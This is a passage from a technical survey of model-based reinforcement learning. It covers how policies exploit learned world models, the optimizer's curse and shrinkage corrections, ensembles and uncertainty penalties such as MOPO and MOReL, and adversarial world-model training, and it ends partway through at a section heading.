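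MBPO trains its policy on many short branched rollouts. On a simulated four-legged robot, it performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a strong method without a model did after 3 million. On Hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, although the model was accurate enough to produce them, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) replaces the fixed rollout length k with one that depends on where the model's uncertainty is low.

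Janner and colleagues also checked whether policies exploited the model. They plotted a trained Hopper policy's return in the model against its return in the environment and found the two highly correlated. In their other environments, the model tended to underestimate the real return. These results are encouraging, but MBPO keeps collecting data with its current policy and refits the model throughout training, so the policy never gets far from the data. MBPO also uses an ensemble of models, which makes any single model's flaw harder to exploit. The results don't carry over to a policy that trains for a long time against a frozen model.

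### Fitting the model against the worst policy

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, change what the model trains for. Their objective is to choose the model M̂ that minimizes

max over π in Π of |J(π) − Ĵ(π)|,

the largest return gap, in either direction, for any policy in a class Π. In the grid, a class that includes the shortcut policy gives the flawed model a worst gap of 0.86, although its error on the recordings is zero. As with value equivalence, errors in an irrelevant background cost the model nothing.

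Searching all policies for the worst one takes a lot of computation, and the paper's theorems mostly concern substitutes for that search. One theorem bounds the gap for every policy in the class Π by the model's average error on the data, multiplied by a coverage constant κ. The constant is Ross and Bagnell's ratio, except that it has to hold for all policies in Π at once. If the data miss a region that some policy in Π can reach, the guarantee fails.

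Another theorem deals with finding such regions. It uses a copy of the real environment in which the reward at each step is the model's one-step prediction error, so the best policy there seeks out the model's mistakes. Dann and colleagues prove that the worst return gap is at most γ L_v times the return of that policy, where L_v limits how sharply the model's value forecast can change between nearby states. They call this a duality, but the theorem gives only an upper bound. For example, a policy that keeps a flickering television in view may accumulate a large prediction error and have no return gap. The bound is also weaker in tasks with contact, where L_v is large.

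The resulting algorithm alternates between refitting the model and sampling more data where the model's error is high. The paper proves that the averaged models and data distributions approach an equilibrium if both sides use learning rules whose average regret goes to zero. This guarantee doesn't cover neural networks trained by gradient descent, so the method has to be tested experimentally.

The most relevant experiment resembles a closed-loop test. Each method collected a million steps from a physics simulator and fitted a model to them. A new policy then trained only in the frozen model before running in the simulator. Over five runs on each of four small control tasks, policies from the new method came close to the best possible return. Policies from a model fitted by maximum likelihood, with data collected by a reward-seeking policy, failed on three of the four. The methods differ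 in both loss and data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. The plots show only real returns, so they show whether the policies transferred but not how well the model predicted their returns.

In a separate test on five tasks, the method cut prediction error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 in regions with abrupt dynamics, such as ground contact. On a pendulum, however, the average error over the whole state space rose from 0.055 to 0.076.

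### From video models to robots

Recent work applies the same kind of training to robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into actions. The model is a video generator, and a learned judge decides from the generated frames whether the task succeeded. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong, with an example of a grasp that succeeds in the generated frames but fails when executed.

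Two of WoVR's countermeasures follow the theory closely. It starts some imagined rollouts from intermediate states, especially ones where the current policy fails, which works like branching. It also refits the video model once, on data from the improved policy. For each suite of ten tasks in the simulated LIBERO benchmark, WoVR used 1,500 trajectories from the starting policy and 1,000 from the improved one. Average success across four suites rose from 40.5% to 69.5% for a weak starting policy, and from 88.1% to 96.0% for a strong one. WMPO, which trains in a video model without refitting it to the improved policy, reached 50.9% and 92.4% with the same number of real trajectories. WoVR also has a better video model than WMPO, so refitting may explain only part of the difference.

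Results on physical robots are more modest. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) compares policies trained in seven world models on two simulated tasks. All of them improved on the starting policy but fell short of policies trained directly in the simulator. On a real robot that had to lift a bottle, policies trained in two of the models got 25% and 30% of the way through the task's stages on average, compared with 10% for the starting policy.

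In *World-Gymnast* (2026), a policy trains in a video model for up to 40 steps at a time, and GPT-4o judges whether it completed the task. On real robots, the policy did significantly better than one trained in a conventional software simulator on three of four tasks. Before the real runs, *World-Gymnast* scored the trained policy in the video model again to estimate its real performance and check that it was safe to test. This check can catch a policy that fails even in the model, but not one that succeeds by exploiting the model's errors, because the same errors are present both times.

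### Executing checkpoints along the way

Comparing the final policy with the starting one can hide a lot. A policy may improve for a while, start exploiting the model and lose half of what it gained, and the final score will still look like progress. To see this, a tester has to follow both returns through training:

1. Measure the imagined and real return of the starting policy. Its gap is the baseline, and it is rarely zero.
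2. Save the policy at regular intervals during training. If the developers refit the model along the way, save each version of that too.
3. Measure each checkpoint's imagined return from fixed start states, as for a single plan. The training log won't do, because its numbers may come from branched rollouts or include a learned value.
4. Execute each checkpoint from the same start states. Score the real runs by the actual task criterion, not by the classifier that supplied the training reward.
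5. Plot both returns against the number of updates, along with some measure of how far the policy's actions have moved from those in the recordings.
6. Repeat with several training runs, since one run may find a flaw that another misses.

The two curves part at the checkpoint where the gap first exceeds the baseline by more than the noise and then stays there. What the curves do after that point matters as much as where it lies:

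| Imagined return | Real return | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises with it | The training transfers so far |
| Rises | Stays level | The policy is improving only in the model |
| Rises | Falls | The policy is exploiting the model |
| Near the maximum from the start | Low | The model is too easy, as in Doom at τ = 0.10 |
| Stays low | Rises above it | The model is pessimistic, and better policies may be going unnoticed |

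At first, exploitation changes the average returns only slightly. When the grid policy takes the shortcut in 10% of episodes, its imagined return has risen by 0.03 and its real return has fallen by 0.06, which a tester could easily attribute to chance. But a robot pushing against a wall is easy to recognize, and the chance of seeing this at least once is 65% in ten real episodes and 88% in twenty. Watching the failures can therefore reveal exploitation before the averages do, particularly if the tester replays the same actions in the model and looks for the moment when the model diverges from the real episode.

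On a physical robot it is safer to run the checkpoints in order, because the later ones are more likely to do something the model got badly wrong. If the tests are expensive but not dangerous, a tester can run the first and last checkpoints, then repeatedly halve the interval in which imagined and real return start to diverge. With 64 checkpoints this takes about six more tests. It only works if the gap persists once it appears, which it may not do when developers refit the model during training. In that case, it helps to score each checkpoint in both the model it trained in and the refitted one. The drop in imagined return shows how much optimism the new data removed.

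The real return may well peak before the imagined return does, and the natural choice is to deploy the checkpoint with the highest real return. The return reported for that checkpoint should come from fresh episodes, because the highest of several noisy averages is usually slightly above the true mean.

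## Correcting for picking the plan that looks best

Each time a planner picks the candidate plan with the highest forecast return, it faces the same bias as a tester who reports the highest of several noisy checkpoint averages. That forecast is high partly because the plan is good and partly because the forecast error happens to be favourable, and only the plan's quality contributes to the return the robot actually gets.

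Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They study decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. For a planner, their "expected disappointment" is the average return gap on the plan it chooses.

### Why unbiased forecasts still disappoint

Suppose n candidate plans have real returns J_1, …, J_n and forecasts Ĵ_1, …, Ĵ_n. Each forecast is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero. Let c be the plan with the highest forecast and b the plan with the highest real return. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves the curse with two inequalities:

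Ĵ_c − J_c ≥ Ĵ_b − J_c ≥ Ĵ_b − J_b

The left inequality holds because no forecast is higher than Ĵ_c, and the right one holds because no real return is higher than J_b. The right end is the error on plan b, which averages zero over the errors because b doesn't depend on the forecasts. The left end is the return gap on the chosen plan, so the gap averages zero or more, and its average is above zero whenever the planner has some chance of choosing a plan worse than b.

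A deterministic trained model makes the same error on the same plan every time, so its errors are averaged over repetitions of the training. If we collected new recordings and retrained the model many times, its forecast for plan 1 would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. A planner using any one of these models will tend to choose a plan that model overestimates.

The proof doesn't depend on where the training data came from. In policy training, the gap opens because the policy moves to states that the recordings don't cover, but the optimizer's curse can occur without that shift. If the recordings contain a thousand examples each of three ways to push a block, and the model is equally accurate on all three, the plan that the planner picks will still do worse on average than the model predicted. A single plan that leads to states outside the recordings may also have a large gap,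 but the optimizer's curse doesn't cause it, because the plan wasn't chosen from a set.

The same bias appears in machine learning as overfitting. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) considers a decision chosen to minimize the average cost over a sample, and derives the bias from Jensen's inequality. The minimum is a concave function, so the lowest sample cost, averaged over samples, is at most the lowest true cost. A planner that scores its candidates on a few sampled rollouts has the same bias, much like a classifier whose training error is lower than its error on new data.

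### How the bias grows with the search

For three plans with the same real return and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, Smith and Winkler give an average disappointment of 0.85. With a standard deviation of σ it is 0.85σ. More candidates make an extreme error more likely:

| Candidates N | Average disappointment, in units of σ | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
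| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 300 | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| 9,000 | 3.8 | 4.27 |

The last two rows have as many candidates as one round of CEM and a full run of 30 rounds. The right column is an upper limit used by Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, and it becomes proportionally more accurate as N grows. It applies to any errors that are *sub-Gaussian*, which means that the average of e^(λε) is at most e^(λ²σ²/2) for every number λ. For a positive λ,

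e^(λ · average of max ε) ≤ average of e^(λ max ε) ≤ sum of the N averages of e^(λε_i) ≤ N e^(λ²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms bounds the average largest error by (ln N)/λ + λσ²/2. This bound is smallest at λ = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N). Going from 100 to 3,000 candidates raises it by only about a third.

Equally good plans are the worst case. When the plans differ, the planner more often picks the best one, and the disappointment falls. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, but an error in their simulation made the published numbers too low. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) gives the right ones:

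| Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Ben-Haim's notes still contain the old numbers, so it's worth checking the original figure against this table before quoting it. At Δ = 1 the best option is picked 73% of the time, but the forecast is still 0.54 too high, partly because the best option is more likely to be picked when its error is favourable.

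The same bias arises when a tester picks the best of several checkpoints. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true success rate of 80% and the tester runs each for 50 episodes. The standard error of each measured success rate is 5.7 percentage points, so the best-looking checkpoint will appear, on average, about 1.54 × 5.7 ≈ 9 points better than it is.

### One reliable plan among a hundred noisy ones

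When all the plans are equally good, picking the one that looks best makes the forecast too high but doesn't lower the real return. It does more harm when the model is more accurate for some plans than for others.

Suppose a robot can push a block along a route that appears often in the recordings. This plan is worth 1.0, and the model's forecast of its value has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The robot can also flick the block in a hundred ways, all worth 0, and the forecasts for these have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The forecast for the push will be close to 1.0, but the highest of the hundred forecasts for flicks averages 2.5. The planner therefore picks the push less than once in a million decisions. Otherwise it executes a flick with a forecast of about 2.5, so the return gap is about 2.5 and the regret is 1.0.

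Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each forecast as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, a distribution that describes how good plans are before anyone looks at the forecasts. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the error is normal with standard deviation σ, Bayes' rule gives a corrected forecast of

m + w(Ĵ − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The noisier the forecast, the smaller w is, and the closer the corrected forecast moves to the prior mean. This is why statisticians call the correction *shrinkage*. Take a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5:

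| Plan | Forecast | w | Corrected forecast | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking noisy plan | 2.5 | 0.25/1.25 = 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reliable plan | 1.0 | 0.25/0.26 = 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.0 |

The planner now chooses the reliable plan in more than 99.9% of decisions.

Shrinkage removes the curse whenever the prior matches the plans the planner actually faces. A plan's corrected forecast is its average real return given all the forecasts. The planner's choice depends only on those forecasts, so the chosen plan's average real return equals its corrected forecast.

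### When shrinkage changes only the forecast

If every forecast is equally noisy and all plans share one prior, w is the same for every plan, so shrinkage moves each forecast towards m by the same proportion and leaves the order of the plans unchanged.

For example, suppose 9,000 plans have real returns spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each forecast has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The forecasts then have a standard deviation of √1.25 ≈ 1.12, so the highest is about 3.8 × 1.12 ≈ 4.3. With w = 0.2, the correction shrinks that forecast to about 0.85, which is also the average real return of the chosen plan. The return gap falls from 3.4 to zero. But the best of the 9,000 plans has a real return of about 1.9, so the regret is about 1.05 with or without the correction.

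*The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate rather than a bad decision. This is right when the forecasts are equally noisy, because picking the plan with the highest forecast is then the best choice. Reducing the regret requires a more accurate model. If the error's standard deviation fell from 1 to 0.5, the chosen plan would be worth 1.35 on average.

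The corrected forecast still matters when the robot can fall back on a trusted controller. If that controller earns 1.5, the planner's choice looks better than the controller at its raw forecast of 4.3 but worse at its corrected forecast of 0.85.

Gelman's post also describes the curse in decisions with several branches, such as a robot that will choose its next push after seeing which way the block slid. Suppose each branch offers two equally good pushes, and the forecasts have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. Choosing the push with the higher forecast overestimates the value of each branch by 0.56 on average. Averaging over many branches reduces the random error but not this bias, because the bias has the same sign in every branch.

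### What happens with a wrong prior

Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy requires someone to supply the distributions, and a wrong prior can undo both benefits. In the example with the hundred noisy plans, any prior standard deviation above about 0.8 makes the planner choose a worthless plan again, because the forecast of 2.5 no longer shrinks enough. A prior centred on 2 is worse, because it raises a noisy plan's forecast from exactly 0 to 1.6, while the reliable plan gets only 1.04.

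A tester with a simulator can estimate the correction by executing a random sample of the planner's candidates and fitting a straight line to real return against imagined return. If the normal model holds and all forecasts are equally noisy, the slope estimates w, since the covariance of Ĵ and J is τ² and the variance of Ĵ is τ² + σ². The fitted line also corrects any constant bias. If some forecasts are noisier than others, one line isn't enough, and the tester needs a noise estimate for each kind of plan.

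The sample must come from the same source as the plans the planner will choose from. Liu and colleagues had their frozen ant-maze model rank eight plans at a time. For plans copied from recordings, the rank correlation between predicted and real cost was 0.41, and the model picked the best of the eight 27% of the time. When each of the eight plans came from a long gradient search, the correlation was −0.03 and the model picked the best one 12% of the time, no better than guessing. A correlation near zero means the slope should be near zero too, so a tester who fitted the line to the recorded plans would put too much weight on forecasts for the optimized ones.

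### Selection bias and systematic bias

The optimizer's curse is usually derived for forecasts that are right on average, but many world models are optimistic even about plans that nobody selected. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) separates the two effects by removing the systematic bias from every estimate, then choosing the option with the highest corrected estimate. Any disappointment that remains on average comes from selection. For four equally good options whose estimates have noise with a standard deviation of 1 and are 0.5 too high on average, the expected disappointment is 1.53, with 0.5 from systematic bias and 1.03 from selection. With ten such options, the total is 2.04, and selection accounts for 75% of it.

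Vilkkumaa and Liesiö applied this to 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure projects, each with 1 to 33 alternatives. They attribute only about 24% of the $2.77 billion total cost overrun to systematic bias. The estimate depends on a statistical model, because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have cost. They also show in simulations that an ordinary regression on the chosen projects alone tends to overstate the systematic share.

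A tester working in a simulator can also execute the rejected plans. The average gap on a random sample of candidates is then the systematic part of the chosen plan's gap, and the rest comes from selection. If the terminal value did cause the optimism that Younger measured, that gap was mostly systematic. A developer can remove a systematic bias by refitting the value function, but selection bias would come back with the next search.

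Removing a bias that differs between options can change which option is chosen, sometimes for the worse. In one simulation by Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, with twenty options of two types, debiasing the estimates lowered the average true value of the chosen option by about 0.40, because it increased the chance of picking an option of the wrong type. Unbiased estimates still need shrinkage when some are noisier than others.

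### How a planner's candidates differ from independent options

The growth with N assumes independent errors, and plans that a planner compares are often nearly the same. If two plans push the block along almost the same path, the model's errors on them are almost the same too. To see the effect, let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. Each error can then be written as

ε_i = √ρ · S + √(1−ρ) · E_i,

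where S is common to all plans and the E_i are independent, all with standard deviation σ. S averages zero and doesn't affect which plan has the highest forecast, so the disappointment is √(1−ρ) times its value for independent errors. With 9,000 candidates and ρ = 0.9 it is 1.2σ instead of 3.8σ.

Jia and colleagues therefore interpret σ as the spread of the part of the error that varies between candidates. To measure how large the common part can be, they executed 30 action sequences from demonstrations on each of 168 simulated manipulation tasks in the Metaworld benchmark. About half of the squared error in predicted cost was common to all 30 sequences. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, the common share was 64%. Using the total error as σ would overestimate the selection bias in both environments.

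Adaptive search is harder to account for because the proof fixes the set of candidates before the errors are known, while CEM samples each new round around the plans with the best predictions so far. Some of those plans scored well because of favourable errors, so the next round samples more plans with similar errors. The candidates become more alike, which reduces the effective number of independent options. They can also move away from the training data, into regions where errors are larger and no longer average zero. These effects push the return gap in opposite directions, so σ√(2 ln N) doesn't reliably predict it for CEM, and Jia and colleagues treat their formulas as hypotheses to test.

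One of their checks shows the gap changing sign with selection. The table gives optimism, real minus predicted cost, on Metaworld tasks with the DINO-WM model:

| Plan | Median optimism |
|---|---|
| Known solution | −0.58 |
| Demonstration sequence closest to the task | −0.23 |
| Lowest predicted cost among 100 demonstration sequences | −0.14 |
| Lowest predicted cost among CEM's final candidates | +0.29 |

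The model underestimated the return of plans chosen without it and overestimated the return of plans CEM found. CEM's plans also lie further from the demonstrations, so the table doesn't show how much of the shift comes from selection alone. Zhang and Li likewise found that the planner's score is worst at ranking the planner's own final candidates.

Rare, large errors can also make the bias far larger than normally distributed errors would. Bakshi and Bose prove that if only the standard deviation σ of the errors over N candidates is known, the top-scored plan can be overrated by as much as σ√(N−1) relative to the average candidate. The worst case is a model that is almost exactly right about every plan but one. If that plan has an error of σ√(N−1) and each of the others has −σ/√(N−1), the errors have mean zero and standard deviation σ. For 256 candidates the limit is about 16σ, compared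 with about 2.8σ for independent normal errors. A world model that wrongly predicts that the pusher passes through the table in one candidate plan is close to this case, and shrinkage based on normal errors would correct far too little of the bias.

### Re-scoring the chosen plan

A planner can use model A to choose a plan and a separately trained model B to predict that plan's return, much as statisticians guard against overfitting by testing on held-out data. If B's errors are unbiased and independent of A's, the choice of plan carries no information about them, so B's prediction for the chosen plan is right on average, however many candidates the planner compared.

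In the example with the hundred noisy plans, A picks a worthless plan and gives it a forecast of about 2.5. B's forecasts for such plans average 0, each with an error of standard deviation 1. Re-scoring corrects the average forecast, but the chosen plan is still worthless. To improve the choice, B would have to compare several plans, and then the curse applies to B too. If A passes B ten equally good plans and B picks the one it scores highest, B's forecast is too high by 1.54σ on average.

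Even letting B veto A's plans reintroduces some bias. Suppose the robot executes A's plan only if B's forecast is above 0.5, which is a trusted controller's return. B will approve 31% of worthless plans, and its forecasts for those will average 1.14. An unbiased check has to include the rejected plans or use a third model's forecasts for the approved ones.

Re-scoring with the same model is a weaker correction. A deterministic model returns the same number each time it evaluates the same plan. In a stochastic model, the search favours plans that the model is wrong about and plans that had lucky rollouts, and fresh rollouts correct only for the luck. After the search, *Second Thoughts* discards the search returns and uses four new rollouts to re-evaluate the chosen plan, along with the action sequence that the learned policy would have taken. The agent follows the plan only if its predicted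 advantage over the policy's sequence is more than twice the standard deviation of that sequence's returns.

With this rule, average success on three precision tasks was 53%, compared with 32% for a version that always followed the planner when it was switched on. The agent used the rule only while collecting training data, and the scores are for the learned policy alone. The rule also includes a threshold, so the gain can't be credited to the fresh rollouts alone. *Second Thoughts* notes that the comparison doesn't correct model errors that affect both sequences.

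Scoring the chosen plan with a second model reduces selection bias only to the extent that the second model's errors differ from the first's. Suppose the errors of models A and B on the same plan are normal with standard deviation σ and correlation r. If all the plans are equally good, B overrates A's choice by r times as much as A does, on average. With 9,000 independent candidates and r = 0.6, A overrates its choice by 3.8σ and B by 2.3σ, so most of the bias remains in B's forecast even though it is 1.5σ lower.

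Training both models on the same recordings makes r larger. It is better to split the recordings between them by whole episodes, because neighbouring steps in one episode are nearly duplicates. Each model then has half the data, so if errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, its errors are about 1.4 times as large as those of a model trained on all of it. A developer can still plan with a model trained on all the data and use the two half-data models only to estimate the selection bias, though that estimate will probably be somewhat too high.

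Splitting the data makes the errors from random sampling independent, but it doesn't help with events that the recordings never show. In the grid example, neither half would include a push against the top cell of the wall, so both models could predict that the cell is open. Bakshi and Bose describe a similar limit in checking a learned reward. If the labels that trained the reward and the rankings used to calibrate it come from the same person, the calibration can't detect that person's bias. A tester can find errors that both models share by executing a sample of the chosen plans and comparing the real returns with both forecasts. If the forecasts agree but the real returns are much lower, the models share the error, and training a third model on the same recordings is unlikely to reveal it.

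## Reducing the gap and reading a smaller one

A second model can check a plan after the search, but a planner can also use several models, called an *ensemble*, to score every candidate during the search. An error in one model then has less influence on which plan the planner picks.

### Averaging over several models

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Each network in the ensemble outputs a probability distribution over the next state. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020), which builds on PETS, describes how the planner scores an action sequence. The planner starts several particles at the current state, moves each through the networks by sampling a next state at every step, and gives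 each particle a reward for its whole trajectory. The sequence's score is the average of these rewards.

Averaging weakens the optimizer's curse because an average has a smaller error than a single forecast. If K models have errors with standard deviation σ on a plan, and any two of these errors have correlation r, the error of the average has standard deviation

σ √(r + (1−r)/K).

For 9,000 equally good, independent candidates, averaging five models with independent errors would lower the expected disappointment from 3.8σ to 1.7σ. If the models' errors are correlated at r = 0.6, it would fall only to 3.1σ, and averaging a hundred models would still leave 3.0σ, because averaging doesn't reduce the errors that all the models share.

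Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, used an ensemble to train a policy instead. Their method, ME-TRPO, trains K networks on the same real data, varying only their initial weights and the order of the training batches. At every imagined step, a randomly chosen network predicts the next state. After every five policy updates, ME-TRPO runs the policy in each network and computes the share of networks in which its return has improved. If the share drops below 70% and doesn't recover within a few more updates, training stops, the policy collects new real data, and the networks train again.

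In the five-by-five grid with the wall, suppose one network out of five wrongly predicts that the top cell of the wall is open. If a random network predicts each step, the robot can keep pushing until that network is picked, which takes five pushes on average. The shortcut then has an imagined return of 0.71, better than the 0.57 for the long way round. Keeping the same network for a whole rollout, as one variant of PETS does, lowers the shortcut's return to 0.17. ME-TRPO's stopping rule would also catch the problem, since the shortcut improves the return in only 20% of the networks. But neither safeguard works if all five networks predict an open cell.

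PETS matched the final performance of model-free methods on several tasks, and on half-cheetah it needed 8 times fewer samples than one of them and 125 times fewer than another. Both PETS and ME-TRPO keep collecting data, so these gains don't measure how an ensemble affects a frozen model. *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025) compares several ways of building an ensemble with the one used in PETS. The PETS-style ensemble scored 5,394 ± 1,441 on half-cheetah, so only large differences between methods would be clear.

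### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

An ensemble average still gives a plan some credit when only one model in five predicts success. A penalty goes further and lowers the reward wherever the model is unsure. This matters most in *offline* reinforcement learning, where a policy has to learn from recordings and can't collect new data to correct the model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the reward r by

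r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the right u and λ, the penalized return J̃(π), meaning the sum of r̃ along imagined rollouts, is never higher than the real return.

The proof starts from an exact equation for the gap, like the one by Shmueli and Shperberg but with the roles swapped. It averages over the states the policy visits in the model, and it uses the real value function V:

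Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ Σ_t γ^t × average of G(s_t, a_t), with G = E_P̂ V − E_P V.

G is how much better the model's next states are than the real ones, judged by their real value. Nobody knows V, but if rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, V lies within ±r_max/(1−γ). G is therefore at most r_max/(1−γ) times the L1 distance between the predicted and the real next-state distribution. (Yu and colleagues call this distance total variation, but by their definition it is the L1 distance.) Now suppose u is at least as large as this distance for every state and action, and set λ = γ r_max/(1−γ). Then γG is never larger than λu, so

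J(π) = Σ_t γ^t × average of [r − γG] ≥ Σ_t γ^t × average of [r − λu] = J̃(π).

The inequality holds for all policies at once, including whichever one the optimizer picks, so choosing the policy with the highest J̃ can't produce a positive gap on average over episodes. It also limits the regret. Let U(π) be the discounted sum of u along π's imagined rollouts, and let π̂ be the policy that maximizes J̃. For any other policy π,

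J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λ U(π).

The last step holds because the penalty lowers π's imagined return by λU(π), and the model may already have underestimated π's return by up to the same amount. The learned policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate, such as the one used to collect the recordings.

The λ in the proof is far too large to use. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, it is 99, so an L1 error of 0.01 at each step lowers the reward by 0.99 per step. A policy that receives the maximum reward throughout would have a penalized return of 1 instead of 100. Yu and colleagues tune λ as a hyperparameter. They set u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, which they say has no theoretical guarantee. A network can predict a narrow distribution and still be wrong. For example, if its training data has no pushes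 against the wall, it can confidently predict an open cell. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that MOPO-style methods typically measure uncertainty by disagreement within the ensemble, which reflects what the networks haven't learned. MOPO's own estimate also includes randomness in the environment, so it penalizes noisy outcomes even when the training data has many examples of them.

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on twelve datasets of recorded motion for simulated robots, with scores scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. MOPO's average score was higher on eleven of them than that of MBPO, the same kind of training without the penalty. The exception was a Hopper dataset that mixes expert runs with mediocre ones. MOPO scored 23.7 there, MBPO scored 56.0, and a policy that simply copied the recorded actions scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer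 Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) criticizes MOPO more generally for often failing to recover expert performance when the data contain it.

### Staying near the data

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, drew a hard boundary around the data instead. Their method labels a state and action unknown if the predictions of any two of its four networks differ by more than a threshold. An imagined rollout that reaches an unknown pair moves to a state called HALT, where the policy receives a large negative reward forever. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this the canonical way to constrain a learned model. Yu and colleagues point out that a hard boundary stops the policy from taking a few risky steps and then returning to familiar states.

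Let α be the largest total variation error among the state-action pairs labelled as known. With rewards between −1 and 1 and correct start states, Kidambi and colleagues prove that the return in the pessimistic model exceeds the real return by at most 2γα/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, that is 19.8 out of a possible range of 200. The pessimistic return can fall much further below the real one, because the bound in that direction grows by up to 200 if the policy reaches an unknown pair right away. The pessimistic return is therefore nearly a lower bound on the real return for every policy, but it is a useful forecast only for policies that stay within the known pairs.

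In MOReL's experiments on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, policies trained without the boundary improved at first, then got worse after a few hundred updates. With the boundary, policies improved almost monotonically, and the return in the pessimistic model tracked the real return without ever substantially exceeding it. MOReL also scored 108.7 on the Hopper dataset where MOPO scored 23.7, so MOPO's low score there is due to its particular penalty or tuning rather than to pessimism in general.

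Pessimism can't make up for missing data. MOReL reached 6,028 on HalfCheetah with data from a partly trained policy, but only 2,698 with the same amount of data from a random one. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that when the best policy visits states outside the data, every offline method loses return in the worst case.

Newer methods treat the boundary of the known region more simply. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends an imagined rollout when it enters a region flagged as unknown, without adding a negative reward, and shows that this is equivalent to planning in a MOReL-style model. A tester should check the sign of the rewards before relying on this method. If the robot receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, ending a rollout early avoids further penalties, and the policy may learn to head for the unknown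 region.

Short branched rollouts and planning with recorded actions also keep the optimizer near the data, but the policy may then do no better than the recordings. Yu and colleagues tested this by relabeling recordings of a running HalfCheetah with rewards for jumping. The best recorded episode earned 1,809, the best model-free method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions earned 1,070, and their model-based method, MOPO, earned 4,017.

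### Fine-tuning on the planner's own trajectories

A developer can also try to correct the errors the planner finds. Agrawal and colleagues tested this in a paper first released in December 2025. They wanted gradient-based planning to match CEM, which takes more than ten times as long. They started with DINO-WM models trained on recorded trajectories and kept the encoder frozen.

The revised paper uses *model-simulator gap* to mean the return gap of a goal-image planner, which is the final latent cost in the simulator minus the cost the model predicted. On PointMaze, where the planner pushes a ball through a maze, gradient-based planning produced a gap and CEM produced almost none, although both used the same model.

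Agrawal and colleagues offer two explanations for why gradient-based planning performs poorly. The first is that the search drives the model into states that the recordings don't contain (*unfamiliar states*), where its errors build up. The second is that the planning cost has so many local minima and flat regions (a *rough landscape*) that gradient descent gets stuck. They built a training method to address each problem.

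*Online World Modeling* addresses unfamiliar states. It uses gradient descent to plan from the start of a recorded trajectory to its end, executes the plan in the simulator, encodes the resulting states, and adds this corrected trajectory to the training data. The idea resembles Ross and Bagnell's.

*Adversarial World Modeling* addresses the rough landscape and needs no simulator. For each recorded step, it looks for small changes δ_z and δ_a to the latent and the action that make the prediction as bad as possible, and trains the model on the changed inputs:

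minimize the average of max over δ_z, δ_a of ‖p(z_t + δ_z, a_t + δ_a) − z_{t+1}‖².

The method finds the changes with a single gradient step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. The target z_{t+1} stays the same although the action has changed, so the model learns to respond less to tiny differences between actions. A gradient planner then has fewer tiny changes it can make that lower the predicted cost without improving the real outcome. If the changes used in training are too large, the model may ignore differences that matter, and in experiments large changes to the latent could significantly degrade planning.

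The table gives success rates in percent, with replanning after every action:

| Task | Gradient planning, original model | After online fine-tuning | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Each rate comes from 50 episodes, so the lead over CEM on PointMaze is three episodes and could easily be chance, while the improvement over the original model is 15 episodes. The comparison with CEM also uses different models, since CEM plans with the original model and the other planner uses the improved one. In the first version of the paper, CEM also improved with the adversarially trained model, from 90% to 98% on PointMaze and from 82% to 94% on Wall. The method's advantage over CEM is therefore mostly speed.

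Adversarial training may not help every planner equally. The first version reports that, after adversarial training, CEM's success on Wall fell from 74% to 30% without replanning but rose with replanning.

### Which explanation the failed fine-tuning weakens

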